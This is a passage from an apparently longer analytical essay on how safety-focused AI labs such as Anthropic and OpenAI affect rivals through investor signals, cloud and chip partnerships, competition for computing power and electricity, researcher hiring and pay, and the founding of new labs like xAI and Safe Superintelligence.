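A $15 billion shortfall also equals only about three months of OpenAI's operating losses, and the company had raised $122 billion in March. The shortfall would have to last much longer before OpenAI had to delay a model.

The listing may also have hurt OpenAI by giving investors a company to compare it with. The investor in both companies cited by the Financial Times thought their valuations should differ by more than 20%, because Anthropic's losses were so much smaller. Anthropic's success convinced investors that a frontier lab could come close to covering its costs, and OpenAI looked worse by that standard. In the formula, this makes the signal effect negative for OpenAI.

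Any boost to the rest of the field was brief. The Tech Portal reported that the Nasdaq index rose by as much as 1.9% at the start of Anthropic's first day of trading, and that NBC attributed the rise to relief about the listing. But US share indexes hit seven-month lows the same day, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). By December, Anthropic was trading at about $1.4 trillion, below its valuation at the offer price. Gavin Ezekowitz, an investment manager quoted in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026), thought the market might be moving away from "investment in compute at any cost". If he is right, a safety-focused lab's listing could make investors more demanding of its rivals.

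### ChatGPT and cheaper sources of money

The investment boom began with ChatGPT, and Anthropic's $4.1 billion valuation came only a few months later. From then until the autumn of 2026, OpenAI usually raised more than it had aimed for. Investors could see OpenAI's users and revenue, so they did not need Anthropic's valuation as evidence that the field was worth funding. If OpenAI counts as a safety-focused lab, much of the boom can be attributed to such labs, but this is already included in the effect of the ChatGPT demonstration, and including it here would count it twice.

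Anthropic's first two rounds also came at the end of a long period of very low interest rates, when investors were funding many kinds of risky start-up. To isolate the effect of the signal on rivals' fundraising, a researcher would have to find rounds whose price surprised investors, then compare what rivals raised afterwards with what they had been expected to raise. Published valuations are of limited use for this because news of a round usually leaks weeks before it closes.

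The largest rivals depend least on the signal. Google and Meta can pay for much of their AI research from advertising, and they can borrow or sell shares on terms that a start-up can't get. Even during the autumn slump, Meta was seeking up to $95 billion from a share sale. Anthropic's valuation may have persuaded their boards that AI was worth the expense, but they did not need it to raise the money. The valuation would have affected funding most for start-ups without large profits, but the investors who might have funded them were also the most likely to buy Anthropic's shares instead.

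## Cloud partnerships and the supply of computing power

Anthropic and OpenAI spend much of the money they raise on computing power from some of their own investors. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each own part of at least one of the two labs, rent chips to it and sell AI models that compete with it. They may build data centres for one lab that later serve another, or use what they learn from a lab in their own models. But while a lab is using those data centres, its rivals have to find computing power elsewhere.

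### How a partnership works

A partnership usually begins when a hyperscaler buys shares in a lab and the lab promises to spend much of the money on the hyperscaler's cloud. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission, who read the companies' internal documents, call this "circular spending" in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). Because the lab has committed to paying for cloud services, the hyperscaler can build data centres and order chips with less risk.

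In September 2023 Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic agreed to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years. If a dollar's worth of computing costs Amazon 60 cents to provide, Amazon would pay $4 billion for the shares, get $4 billion back in fees and spend $2.4 billion providing the service, so the shares would cost it a net $2.4 billion. This discount disappears if Amazon could have sold the same computing to someone else.

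Later contracts tie funding more closely to construction. Anthropic must pay Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036, even if it uses less, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*. Amazon will lend or invest up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches set amounts of computing capacity. The chipmaker Broadcom may lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to rent Broadcom's own equipment. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, adds that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic's revenue.

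Rivals could benefit from such a partnership in several ways:

- Other hyperscalers may respond by funding labs of their own.
- A hyperscaler may improve its chips with one lab's help and then sell them to others.
- Profits and knowledge from the partnership may help the hyperscaler build its own models.
- If the lab fails, its rivals may be able to rent the data centres it leaves behind. One hyperscaler told itself that it could resell its partner's capacity or use it internally, the FTC found.

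### Microsoft's fear of Google

The first of these partnerships began in July 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its only cloud provider. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, had explained the motive in an email six weeks earlier. The email became public in 2024 through the US Justice Department's antitrust case against Google, as Quartz reported.

In *Thoughts on OpenAI*, Scott (2019) told Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its co-founder Bill Gates that he was "very, very worried" about Google's lead in training models. Microsoft had taken about six months to reproduce BERT-large, a Google language model with 340 million parameters, because its computing systems weren't good enough, even though it already knew the design. Google had used that time to put BERT into products and move on to larger models. Scott thought Microsoft was several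 years behind in the scale of its machine learning.

Nadella replied the same day that the email explained "why I want us to do this" and why Microsoft would make sure its infrastructure staff delivered. He evidently expected the deal to improve Microsoft's own computing systems as well as OpenAI's models. Most of the email is still secret, but the two men were writing privately and had little reason to exaggerate.

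Scott was worried about Google, not OpenAI, so Microsoft would have had a reason to build bigger machines even without OpenAI. But he also wrote that he had been wrong to dismiss OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain while they competed at games. He was impressed by how their ambitions shaped everything from chips to data centres. OpenAI and DeepMind, both safety-focused labs, had therefore helped to change his mind about what Microsoft needed to build.

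Gates also needed convincing, and Hao writes in *Empire of AI* that a demonstration of GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, won him over before Microsoft invested. The demonstration gave Microsoft a reason to choose OpenAI as its partner, and Microsoft wanted to move quickly because it feared Google.

In May 2020 Microsoft announced a supercomputer that it had built exclusively for OpenAI, and said it was one of the five most powerful publicly known. Microsoft had struggled to train BERT a year earlier, but by building this machine it learned how to build others like it, with guidance from a demanding customer. Without OpenAI, Microsoft might have needed another year or two to learn this, though there is no direct evidence for any particular figure.

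### Anthropic's partners

Anthropic has never relied on one cloud company for long. The table lists its main deals as the companies announced them or the press reported them. Trainium is Amazon's AI chip, and the TPU is Google's chip, which Broadcom helps design.

| Date | Partner | Funding for Anthropic | What Anthropic agreed to buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Google | Up to $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion of cloud services |
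| September 2023 | Amazon | Up to $4 billion | $4 billion of cloud services |
| November 2024 | Amazon | $4 billion | Trainium capacity for training future models |
| October 2025 | Google | – | Up to 1 million TPUs, using more than 1 gigawatt |
| November 2025 | Microsoft and Nvidia | Up to $15 billion | $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud; up to 1 gigawatt of Nvidia systems |
| March–April 2026 | Google and Broadcom | Up to $42 billion in loans from Broadcom | About 3.5 gigawatts of TPUs from 2027 |
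| April 2026 | Amazon | $5 billion, and up to $20 billion more | Over $100 billion of cloud services; up to 5 gigawatts |
| May 2026 | SpaceX | – | Nvidia chips at $1.25 billion a month |
| July 2026 | AMD | Some, tied to AMD's equipment | Up to 2 gigawatts |
| August 2026 | Volta | – | $10 billion of cloud services over six years |

Some of the 2026 details come from *Anthropic's S-1*, by the investment firms InterCapital and Augment. The AMD figure comes from SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026).

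Anthropic expected to have more than 3.5 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026, which would use enough electricity for all the homes in Chicago, and aimed to double that in 2027, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource*. Amazon said in October 2025 that its Rainier project, built for Anthropic, was running nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips.

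Published totals for these commitments range from $517 billion to $900.9 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* explains that the totals come from different dates and cover different things. Some include contracts that Anthropic can cancel or capacity it has only reserved.

### How hyperscalers answered each other

Microsoft extended its partnership with OpenAI in January 2023. Amazon announced an investment in Anthropic later that year, and Google announced its largest 2023 investment in Anthropic about a month after Amazon. Amazon and Google probably wanted a leading lab as a customer partly because Microsoft had one. If so, OpenAI's partnership sped up Anthropic, another safety-focused lab, more than any other company. The FTC also lists later deals between large cloud companies and the developers Mistral, Inflection, Adept and Character.AI.

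By 2026 the cloud partners were largely willing to supply competing labs. Microsoft sold computing to Anthropic, and Amazon sold it to OpenAI. OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon in November 2025, and in February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. Amazon may have wanted a second large customer because Anthropic was buying so much from Google. But OpenAI was looking for computing wherever it could find it and had recently gained more freedom to buy from Microsoft's competitors, so it would probably have approached Amazon even if Anthropic had never existed.

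### Whether Anthropic's chips reached its rivals

When the FTC published its study in January 2025, customers could only rent Amazon's and Google's AI chips, through the companies' clouds. If Anthropic helped turn these chips into products that its rivals wanted, one would expect OpenAI or Meta to have gone on to use them.

OpenAI started using Amazon's Trainium chips, agreeing in its February 2026 deal with Amazon to use about 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity. By then, Anthropic had been training on Trainium for over a year and had worked with Amazon's engineers on the design of future versions. The FTC reports that an unnamed participant in one partnership estimated that such joint work had given the cloud provider more performance for its money.

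This is the strongest case of a rival getting a chip that Anthropic helped develop, but Amazon's offer of up to $50 billion gave OpenAI another reason to accept Trainium. The benefit to OpenAI is also smaller than 2 gigawatts, because it could have spent the money on Nvidia chips instead. If Trainium is 20% cheaper for the same work and Anthropic's help accounts for a quarter of the saving, OpenAI gets about 5% more computing from that part of its budget because of Anthropic.

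The evidence for Google's TPUs is weaker. Meta reportedly agreed in February 2026 to rent TPUs in a deal worth billions of dollars, four months after Anthropic's order for up to a million. OpenAI tested TPUs in 2025 but said it had no plans to use them on a large scale. However, Google had used TPUs for its own models for a decade, including to train PaLM and Gemini, so Meta had little need for Anthropic to show that the chips worked.

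Anthropic may have done more to change how Google's TPU chips are sold. Augment describes a financing arrangement in which a separate company buys TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for data centres in several US states. Lenders and data-centre operators that have taken part can repeat the arrangement for Meta. But TPUs suit fewer customers than Nvidia's chips. A ratings analyst quoted by Fortune thought TPUs would be harder to lease to someone else if Anthropic stopped paying, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*.

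With AMD's chips, OpenAI probably influenced Anthropic rather than the reverse. OpenAI agreed to use 6 gigawatts of them in October 2025, nine months before Anthropic ordered up to 2 gigawatts.

### What hyperscalers gain for their own models

Amazon and Google have made large profits on their Anthropic shares, at least on paper. According to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Amazon reported a gain of $12.3 billion in one quarter, mainly from this stake. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* quotes an investor's filing showing an increase of $50.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026.

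Before a company can spend a paper gain on chips, it has to sell the shares or borrow against them, which became easier once Anthropic listed in November. Bloomberg calculated that Amazon owned about 9% of Anthropic (*Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, carried by Hindustan Times). That stake was worth about $135 billion at the offer price. Even so, the extra wealth probably changed Amazon's and Google's plans very little, since both could already pay for their own models.

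The hyperscalers also earn cash fees by selling Claude to their own customers. Anthropic's payments to these and other sales partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier. At that rate, the increase is $5.4 billion a year, less than 1% of what the largest technology companies were spending on data centres and equipment.

Knowledge from the labs may be worth more to cloud providers than the money. The FTC found that one hyperscaler saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model became competitive. At least one planned to train its models on its partner's outputs, which is distillation with permission. Some partners also placed engineers in each other's companies. The FTC withheld which company did what in its published report, so none of these findings can be attributed to Anthropic's partners rather than OpenAI's.

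A partnership can also slow a hyperscaler's own research. Executives at one company agreed that "double-spend[ing]" on generative AI made little sense when they had already invested in a lab. When Microsoft and OpenAI revised their agreement in October 2025, they announced that Microsoft could now pursue AGI independently, which suggests the old terms had held it back. Amazon, however, developed its Nova models while investing in Anthropic.

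For their study, FTC staff saw documents only up to September 2024 and did not try to measure the effect on competition. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) describes the study as brief and narrow. The study shows that hyperscalers hoped to learn from the labs, but it can't show how many months they gained.

### Anthropic's share of the building boom

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025, according to a Financial Times count after first-quarter results. Anthropic's obligations total $900.9 billion but run until 2045, so the two figures can only be compared year by year.

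EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the amount due in the next year. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* gives Anthropic's actual computing bill and an estimate of what its largest deals will cost.

| Anthropic's spending on computing | Billions of dollars a year | Share of $725 billion |
|---|---|---|
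| Actual bill, first half of 2026, doubled | 17.9 | 2.5% |
| Average owed to Google, Amazon and Microsoft | 35 | 5% |
| Due in the year from 30 September 2026 | 70.7 | 10% |
| Five largest deals, once suppliers have delivered everything | 103 | 14% |

The second row spreads the $121.3 billion promised to Google and the $44.9 billion promised to Microsoft over seven years, and the $110 billion promised to Amazon over ten. This row is the fairest comparison because much of the remaining promised spending goes to companies outside the four, such as SpaceX, Broadcom and smaller cloud firms.

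Hyperscalers pay for a data centre before they collect rent on it, so Anthropic's rent can't be compared directly with their capital spending. As an upper limit, if all of the $276 billion promised to the three companies went on buildings and chips, and they built everything within three years, it would come to $92 billion a year, or about 13% of the $725 billion. The true share must be lower, because some of the rent covers electricity, staff and profit. But the $725 billion includes spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, so Anthropic's share of AI spending alone would be higher.

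Most of the boom must therefore have other causes. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing in 2025, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026). In 2026 it was on course to spend about $11 billion more, while the four companies were planning to spend $315 billion more. They were building partly for Anthropic's future orders, but they had many other customers. In 2024 Microsoft and Amazon said they had less AI capacity than customers wanted. Without Anthropic, they would have sold at least part of the capacity it used to someone else.

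The share would be much larger if it included OpenAI. Altman said in November 2025 that OpenAI had committed about $1.4 trillion over eight years, or $175 billion a year. OpenAI later gave investors a lower figure of about $600 billion by 2030.

Hyperscalers build some data centres only because of Anthropic, but even these help its rivals little at first, because Anthropic is using them. Rivals benefit later if Anthropic gives up some of the capacity or if large orders make the next chips and data centres cheaper.

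### When one lab's computing power is another's shortage

In the short run, buying computing power takes it away from others. Anthropic says it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and suppliers can't do much to increase deliveries sooner than that. When a large buyer arrives, prices and waiting times rise. Suppliers respond by producing more, and other buyers respond by buying less. The share of a new order that comes from extra production is roughly

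s ÷ (s + d)

where s is the percentage by which suppliers increase production when the price rises by 1%, and d is the percentage by which other buyers cut their orders.

Suppose d is 0.8, and s is 0.2 in the first year and 2.4 after several years. If Anthropic orders 1 gigawatt, suppliers at first produce only 0.2 gigawatts more, and other buyers lose 0.8. After several years, suppliers produce 0.75 gigawatts more, and other buyers lose 0.25. Other buyers never end up with more than they started with. Anthropic's orders would increase its rivals' computing power only if suppliers became cheaper as they grew, or if the hyperscalers built more than Anthropic used.

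Plenty of evidence points to a shortage. In late 2023 some developers waited months to rent AI chips. According to the FTC, one hyperscaler complained internally that a few large customers with steep discounts were using too many of its scarce chips, which was causing "hoarding behavior". Another document describes start-ups that needed chips for short periods and could not get them. But these were mostly small developers, not frontier rivals. In 2026 the head of the computing company Modal told The Indian Express that Anthropic was "gobbling up a lot of the capacity". Memory chips were also scarce.

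Electricity was another constraint. In September 2026 Anthropic reportedly paid $3.4 billion to take over another company's orders for 1.7 gigawatts of gas-powered generators, according to Pakistan Times' *Anthropic Reportedly Signs $3.4 Billion Deal to Secure Power*. The other company had placed the orders about two years earlier, so the deal added no generators to the supply and left 1.7 gigawatts less for other buyers. Worldwide orders for gas turbines exceeded 100 gigawatts, but factories could make only 60 to 70 gigawatts a year.

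Anthropic also used suppliers that its larger rivals might have ignored. It signed its $10 billion contract with Volta about a week after that company launched (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup*). It also hired companies that had mined cryptocurrency and already had land and power. One of them was short of electricians in upstate New York because a football stadium also needed them, so it brought in workers from other areas at extra cost. Such spending adds capacity, but a new data centre still needs chips from the same few manufacturers.

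The deal with SpaceX affects a rival most directly, because SpaceX owns xAI. Anthropic rents chips in the Colossus data centres, which xAI could otherwise use to train Grok. In return, SpaceX receives up to $120.5 billion by 2029, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. That is more than it raised in its stock-market listing. SpaceX must spend part of the money on electricity and upkeep, but it can use the rest to buy newer chips for xAI. The deal probably slows xAI down at first and may speed it up by 2028. Anthropic can cancel most of it with 90 days' notice, so SpaceX can't rely on the full amount.

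Google faces a similar choice, since a TPU it rents to Anthropic can't train Gemini. Chinese labs lose little from Anthropic's orders, because US export controls already keep most of the best chips from them.

A rough calculation shows how much time a rival would lose or gain from a change in its computing power. OpenAI said its capacity had about tripled each year from 2023 to 2025, reaching 1.9 gigawatts. If a rival growing at that rate has 10% less computing power than it planned, it reaches each planned level about five weeks late. If it has 5% more because chips have become cheaper, it reaches each level a little over two weeks early. Both percentages are hypothetical, but Anthropic's orders would need to change a rival's computing power by about 20% to delay or speed it up by even two months. Suppliers were sold out in 2026, so the orders were more likely to reduce a rival's computing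 power than to increase it.

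## Recruitment, departures and new labs

Frontier labs compete for people as well as chips. Few researchers have experience of training the largest models, and a safety-focused lab that recruits them affects its rivals in four ways:

- It takes people from rivals, which slows the rivals down.
- It attracts people who would not have joined an ordinary technology company. Some of them later leave for rivals, which speeds those rivals up.
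- People take ideas with them when they change jobs, which speeds up the company they join.
- It bids up pay. Higher pay makes hiring harder for rivals but draws more people into the field.

Staff may also leave to start companies of their own, which creates new rivals.

### Who moves where

The best-known figures on moves between labs come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that analysed public LinkedIn profiles for 2023 and 2024. It found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. For DeepMind, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1.

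A more recent analysis by the British company Zeki Data uses public information compiled in August 2026 and covers 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. It leaves out managers, executives and interns. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that 25% of the people who had left DeepMind in the previous 12 months went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

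In the table, the retention figures are SignalFire's and the rest are Zeki's.

| Company | Still there after two years | Hires per departure | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) | 152% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) | – |

Anthropic's retention lead over DeepMind means very little. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, the figure covers people who joined between 2021 and early 2023, when Anthropic was small. If it hired 200 people in that time, chance alone could easily move its retention rate by three percentage points.

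The number of hires per departure depends heavily on how fast a company is growing. If two labs each start the year with 100 researchers and lose ten, the one that grows by 27% has to hire 37 people, or 3.7 per departure. The one that grows by 152% has to hire 162, or about 16 per departure, although its staff are no more likely to stay. Much of the gap between Anthropic and DeepMind could therefore come from Anthropic's growth.

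The 11-to-1 ratio compares numbers of people, so it also depends on the size of each lab. Tom's Hardware's *Despite $2M salaries, Meta can't keep AI staff* reports that 10.6 people moved from DeepMind to Anthropic for each one who went the other way. If DeepMind had four times as many engineers as Anthropic, and the same share of each moved to the other, the ratio would be 4 to 1. Anthropic was still attracting more people than the difference in size would explain, but engineers' preference for it was probably weaker than 11 to 1.

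### How much rivals lose

Anthropic's recruitment has slowed DeepMind's growth but not stopped it. Suppose 100 researchers leave DeepMind in a year and 200 join. By Zeki's figures, 25 of those who leave go to Anthropic. If Anthropic did not exist, perhaps ten of the 25 would have stayed, and DeepMind would have grown by 110 people instead of 100. The other 15 would have left anyway. If they had chosen among the remaining employers in the usual proportions, about four would have gone to Meta and three to OpenAI. Several rivals would therefore each have a few more researchers without Anthropic. The figure of ten is a guess, and the example leaves out people who would have joined DeepMind if Anthropic had not hired them first.

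Zeki also found that 19.2% of DeepMind's leavers specialised in language models and multimodal systems (which also handle images or sound), compared with 15.6% of its recruits. With two recruits for every leaver, DeepMind would have gained about 31 such specialists for every 19 it lost, although Nolan calls the difference in percentages a net loss. DeepMind may still have lost experience, since a new recruit can't immediately replace someone who has trained several generations of models.

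Two senior departures in June 2026 show this better than the totals do. Noam Shazeer, who co-led Google's Gemini models and co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, announced on 17 June that he was joining OpenAI. Google confirmed his departure in a statement to Reuters (*Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI*). OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said Shazeer would lead its research on model architecture, according to Hindustan Times' *Star Google researcher joins OpenAI in coup for ChatGPT creator*.

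John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for DeepMind's protein-structure model AlphaFold, announced two days later that he was joining Anthropic. Constantin (2026) reported the move the same day in *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic*. Jumper wrote that he would take some time off first, and did not say what he would do at Anthropic.

Jumper's departure probably hurt Google's coding work more than its biology. According to Mint's *Google DeepMind loses Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic*, which cites Bloomberg, he had moved from scientific research to Google's AI coding team. So Anthropic hired someone who was helping Google catch up with it. Two other AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed him.

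Anthropic's recruitment does little to slow Chinese developers. Fortune (2026) noted in an article on departures from American start-ups that Chinese developers are not competing for the same researchers.

### People who came because of safety

Safety gives some researchers a reason to work on frontier models when they might never have done so otherwise, and they can end up advancing capabilities. Hao describes an example at OpenAI, where Dario Amodei oversaw safety projects, including early work on RLHF. He wanted language models good enough for people to discuss values with, so he began working with Alec Radford, who had built the first GPT model. Amodei later insisted on using 10,000 Nvidia chips at once to train GPT-3, although many colleagues doubted it would work and some wanted to scale up more gradually.

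It is less clear that Amodei would have stayed out of the field otherwise. He had already worked on speech recognition at Baidu, so concern about safety may have influenced which lab he joined more than whether he worked on AI.

Anthropic also recruits heavily from companies that don't build frontier models. The Pragmatic Engineer's ranking of the companies Anthropic hires from puts the payments company Stripe third, behind Google and Meta, and the data company Databricks sixth. OpenAI also hires from Stripe and Databricks, so some of these engineers would probably have moved into frontier AI anyway. The ranking does not show how many of them chose Anthropic because of safety.

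Few of Anthropic's recruits have had time to leave for rivals, because most joined recently. OpenAI has lost more staff to other companies. *AI Talent Wars a Wildcard for Founders & Investors as Valuations Soar* (Renbarger and Weber, 2026) reports that numerous researchers left OpenAI for Meta, Anthropic and others during 2025. If OpenAI counts as a safety-focused lab, it is an example of one that has trained many people who now work for its rivals.

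### Whether to send safety-minded engineers to these labs

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice to people who want to do good, has recommended that talented engineers work at Anthropic. Critics in the AI safety community think this speeds up the AI race. They point to the safety-minded staff who helped OpenAI build GPT-2 and GPT-3, and argue that these people should have opposed scaling instead. Supporters reply that companies will build such models anyway, so it is better for careful people to work at those companies.

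How much a new engineer helps a safety-focused lab or its rivals depends largely on whom the lab would have hired instead. If the next candidate would have done the job 90% as well, the engineer who takes it adds only the remaining 10% to the lab's work. But the other candidate may then join a rival, so the engineer could speed up that rival without ever leaving the safety-focused lab.

By the same reasoning, a safety researcher does less good by joining if the lab would otherwise have hired someone who cares about safety nearly as much. Career advisers therefore have a stronger case for recommending hard-to-fill safety posts than general engineering jobs with many qualified applicants.

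A job title does not determine what someone will work on. Amodei, for example, began with safety research on human feedback and went on to work on GPT-3. An adviser who recommends only safety jobs has to consider how easily a company can move people to other work, and whether the research itself will make its products more capable, as RLHF did.

### Geoffrey Irving's memo and other ideas that moved

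Geoffrey Irving, a research lead on the safety side of OpenAI, left for DeepMind in October 2019 and took his memo on scaling language models with him. According to Hao, the memo also argued for the "pure language" hypothesis, the idea that a system could become generally intelligent by learning from text alone.

The memo alone can't have sped up DeepMind by much. OpenAI published its scaling laws three months after Irving moved, and the GPT-3 paper four months after that. DeepMind would therefore have seen strong public evidence for the same idea within about seven months. Irving may have made the lab quicker to respond once that evidence appeared, and he later became one of the senior researchers behind its large model Gopher.

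This is still good evidence that safety staff carry ideas about capabilities with them when they change labs. Irving could be useful to DeepMind without taking any code or secret data, because his judgement about what to work on was valuable and a researcher can hardly avoid bringing that to a new job.

Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) describes the most sought-after researchers as people who know which ideas to pursue and how to run enormous experiments. They can also persuade other scientists to join them. Published papers rarely contain such knowledge, which is why a company may pay so much for someone whose best work is already public.

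Far more people move from OpenAI and DeepMind to Anthropic than the reverse, so most of the ideas that spread this way probably benefit Anthropic. But a single well-informed person can carry an important idea, so the 11-to-1 ratio does not mean that DeepMind learns only one-eleventh as much as Anthropic does.

Companies try to limit these leaks with contracts. Fortune (2025) reported that AI companies were using strict noncompetes, which bar people from working for a competitor for a set time after they leave. Keeping a researcher at home for a year slows both companies, because the old employer loses the researcher's work and the new one receives ideas that are a year out of date.

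Secrecy can also drive researchers to leave. Nolan reports that DeepMind began holding back some commercially sensitive papers on generative AI for six months. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, noted that DeepMind's recruitment worsened at the same time, although a shift towards commercial work on Gemini could also explain this. If the delay did drive researchers away, they took some of the withheld methods with them to competitors.

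### Pay

The bidding for researchers goes back to OpenAI's first day, when it and DeepMind, both safety-focused labs, were competing for OpenAI's founding staff. OpenAI had planned to pay them a base salary of $175,000 a year. On 11 December 2015, Altman wrote to his cofounders that DeepMind was about to make them all "massive counteroffers", according to Business Insider. He proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000, which would have roughly doubled the base salary at the upper end.

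Meta bid much higher in 2025, when it hired Alexandr Wang, head of the data company Scale AI, and began offering some researchers more than $100 million. Newcomer's *Hot AI Summer* treats this as the start of the current contest. Mark Zuckerberg often made the offers himself, to people at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Apple. According to OODA Loop, Amodei said Anthropic would not match them because that would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta had not approached. Meta was apparently reacting more to its own weakness in AI than to Anthropic's pay.

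Anthropic still pushed pay up through its shares. Because its valuation rose steeply, an engineer who received $1 million in shares in March 2025 might have had well over $10 million by November 2026, even after dilution from new shares sold to investors. In June 2026 Axios wrote that their coming stock-market listings gave Anthropic and OpenAI an advantage over companies that were already public. Anthropic has since listed and lost some of that advantage.

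Rising pay is more likely to hold back new labs than large rivals such as Google or Meta, which can afford it. If a company employs 1,000 researchers at $1 million each, a 20% rise costs it $200 million a year, about 1% of what Anthropic was spending on computing in 2026. But a start-up with $2 billion would use up a quarter of its money by matching five offers of $100 million.

Competing for staff also takes up employees' time. SignalFire (2026) found that 9.2% of staff at six frontier labs worked in human resources and recruiting, a larger share than at the big technology companies. In the long run, high pay should persuade more students and engineers to enter the field. That would speed up every developer, though people who have yet to train would take several years to contribute.

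### OpenAI as an answer to Google

The clearest evidence that one lab can provoke the founding of another comes from OpenAI's early emails. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects messages made public through Musk's lawsuit against Altman and others that OpenAI published in 2024. Each side had reasons to be selective, but the people who wrote the messages in 2015 were not yet preparing for a court case.

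On 25 May 2015, Altman told Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI. If AI was coming anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* shows that he proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" and thought it could attract many of the 50 best people in the field. Under his plan, a non-profit would hold the technology for the world, and its staff would earn about as much as they could at a start-up.

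Musk was particularly worried about DeepMind. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* reports that he wrote in 2016 that it would be "really bad news" if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". His cofounders later recalled his concern that Hassabis could use AGI to create a dictatorship.

The founders also planned safeguards. In October 2015 Altman suggested that he and Musk become the first members of a "Safety Board", according to The Verge. In an email from that November, published by OpenAI, he planned bylaws requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. The plan therefore combined concern about safety with a wish to build AGI before Google did.

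DeepMind thus helped bring about a competitor, though Google's ownership probably mattered more than DeepMind's research. Altman named Google in his email, and he might have wanted an alternative to Google's other AI researchers even if DeepMind had stayed independent. OpenAI also hired people who had been doing capability research at established companies, such as Sutskever from Google.

### Anthropic and the split at OpenAI

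Anthropic's founders left OpenAI after disagreements with its leaders about safety and the company's direction. Concern about safety seems to have been their main reason, but it was closely tied to their dispute with management. They might have stayed if they had trusted management to handle the models they were building. They also had an ambition to train frontier models themselves rather than only study other companies' models.

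The founders of Anthropic had worked on both capabilities and safety at OpenAI. Dario Amodei had been vice-president of research, and Tom Brown was first author on the GPT-3 paper. Daniela Amodei had run safety and policy, and Chris Olah had led interpretability research.

Losing people who knew how to train GPT-3 should have slowed OpenAI down, but losing safety researchers could weaken its precautions without slowing its capabilities work.

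Losing staff to Anthropic may have delayed OpenAI, but OpenAI still released ChatGPT less than two years after Anthropic's founding. It had money, chips and many researchers who stayed, so it could replace the people it lost. Anthropic became a lasting competitor for OpenAI's staff and customers.

### xAI and Musk's quarrel with OpenAI

Musk founded xAI in 2023, five years after leaving OpenAI's board. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI's leaders said that he tried and failed to make the company part of Tesla, told them they would fail, and then "started a competitor". This is one side's account of a dispute, but it fits the order of events.

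Musk's fear of AI also seems genuine, since he had expressed it long before he had a rival company to promote. But it did not stop him from starting one. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and he set up xAI the same month.

The quarrel and Musk's ambition to compete explain the founding of xAI better than concern about safety does. Its first researchers came mostly from capability work at companies such as DeepMind, OpenAI and Google. Their departure slowed those companies slightly, but Musk gave the researchers money and computing power to build another series of frontier models. Since Musk helped to found OpenAI and then lost control of it, xAI might well not exist if OpenAI had never been founded. That makes xAI a stronger example of a safety-focused lab creating a rival than Anthropic, whose founders wanted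 to make safety their main purpose.

### Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines

Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 after supporting the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman the year before. He disagreed with the company's commercial direction, according to Verdict's *AI startups are losing talent; Are defections the de facto?*. Concern about safety, the dispute with Altman and his ambition to build superintelligence himself all help to explain why he founded Safe Superintelligence.

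Sutskever had spent much of his career on capabilities, but he had most recently co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling systems more intelligent than people. The team's other leader, Jan Leike, resigned the same week, saying that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety, and went to Anthropic. OpenAI lost its most senior safety researchers, and there was little sign that its product releases slowed.

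Meta tried to buy Safe Superintelligence, failed, and in June 2025 hired its cofounder Daniel Gross as an executive. The start-up was small, so it had probably taken very little capacity from rivals. But by bringing a well-known team together, it had given Meta another target for acquisition and hiring.

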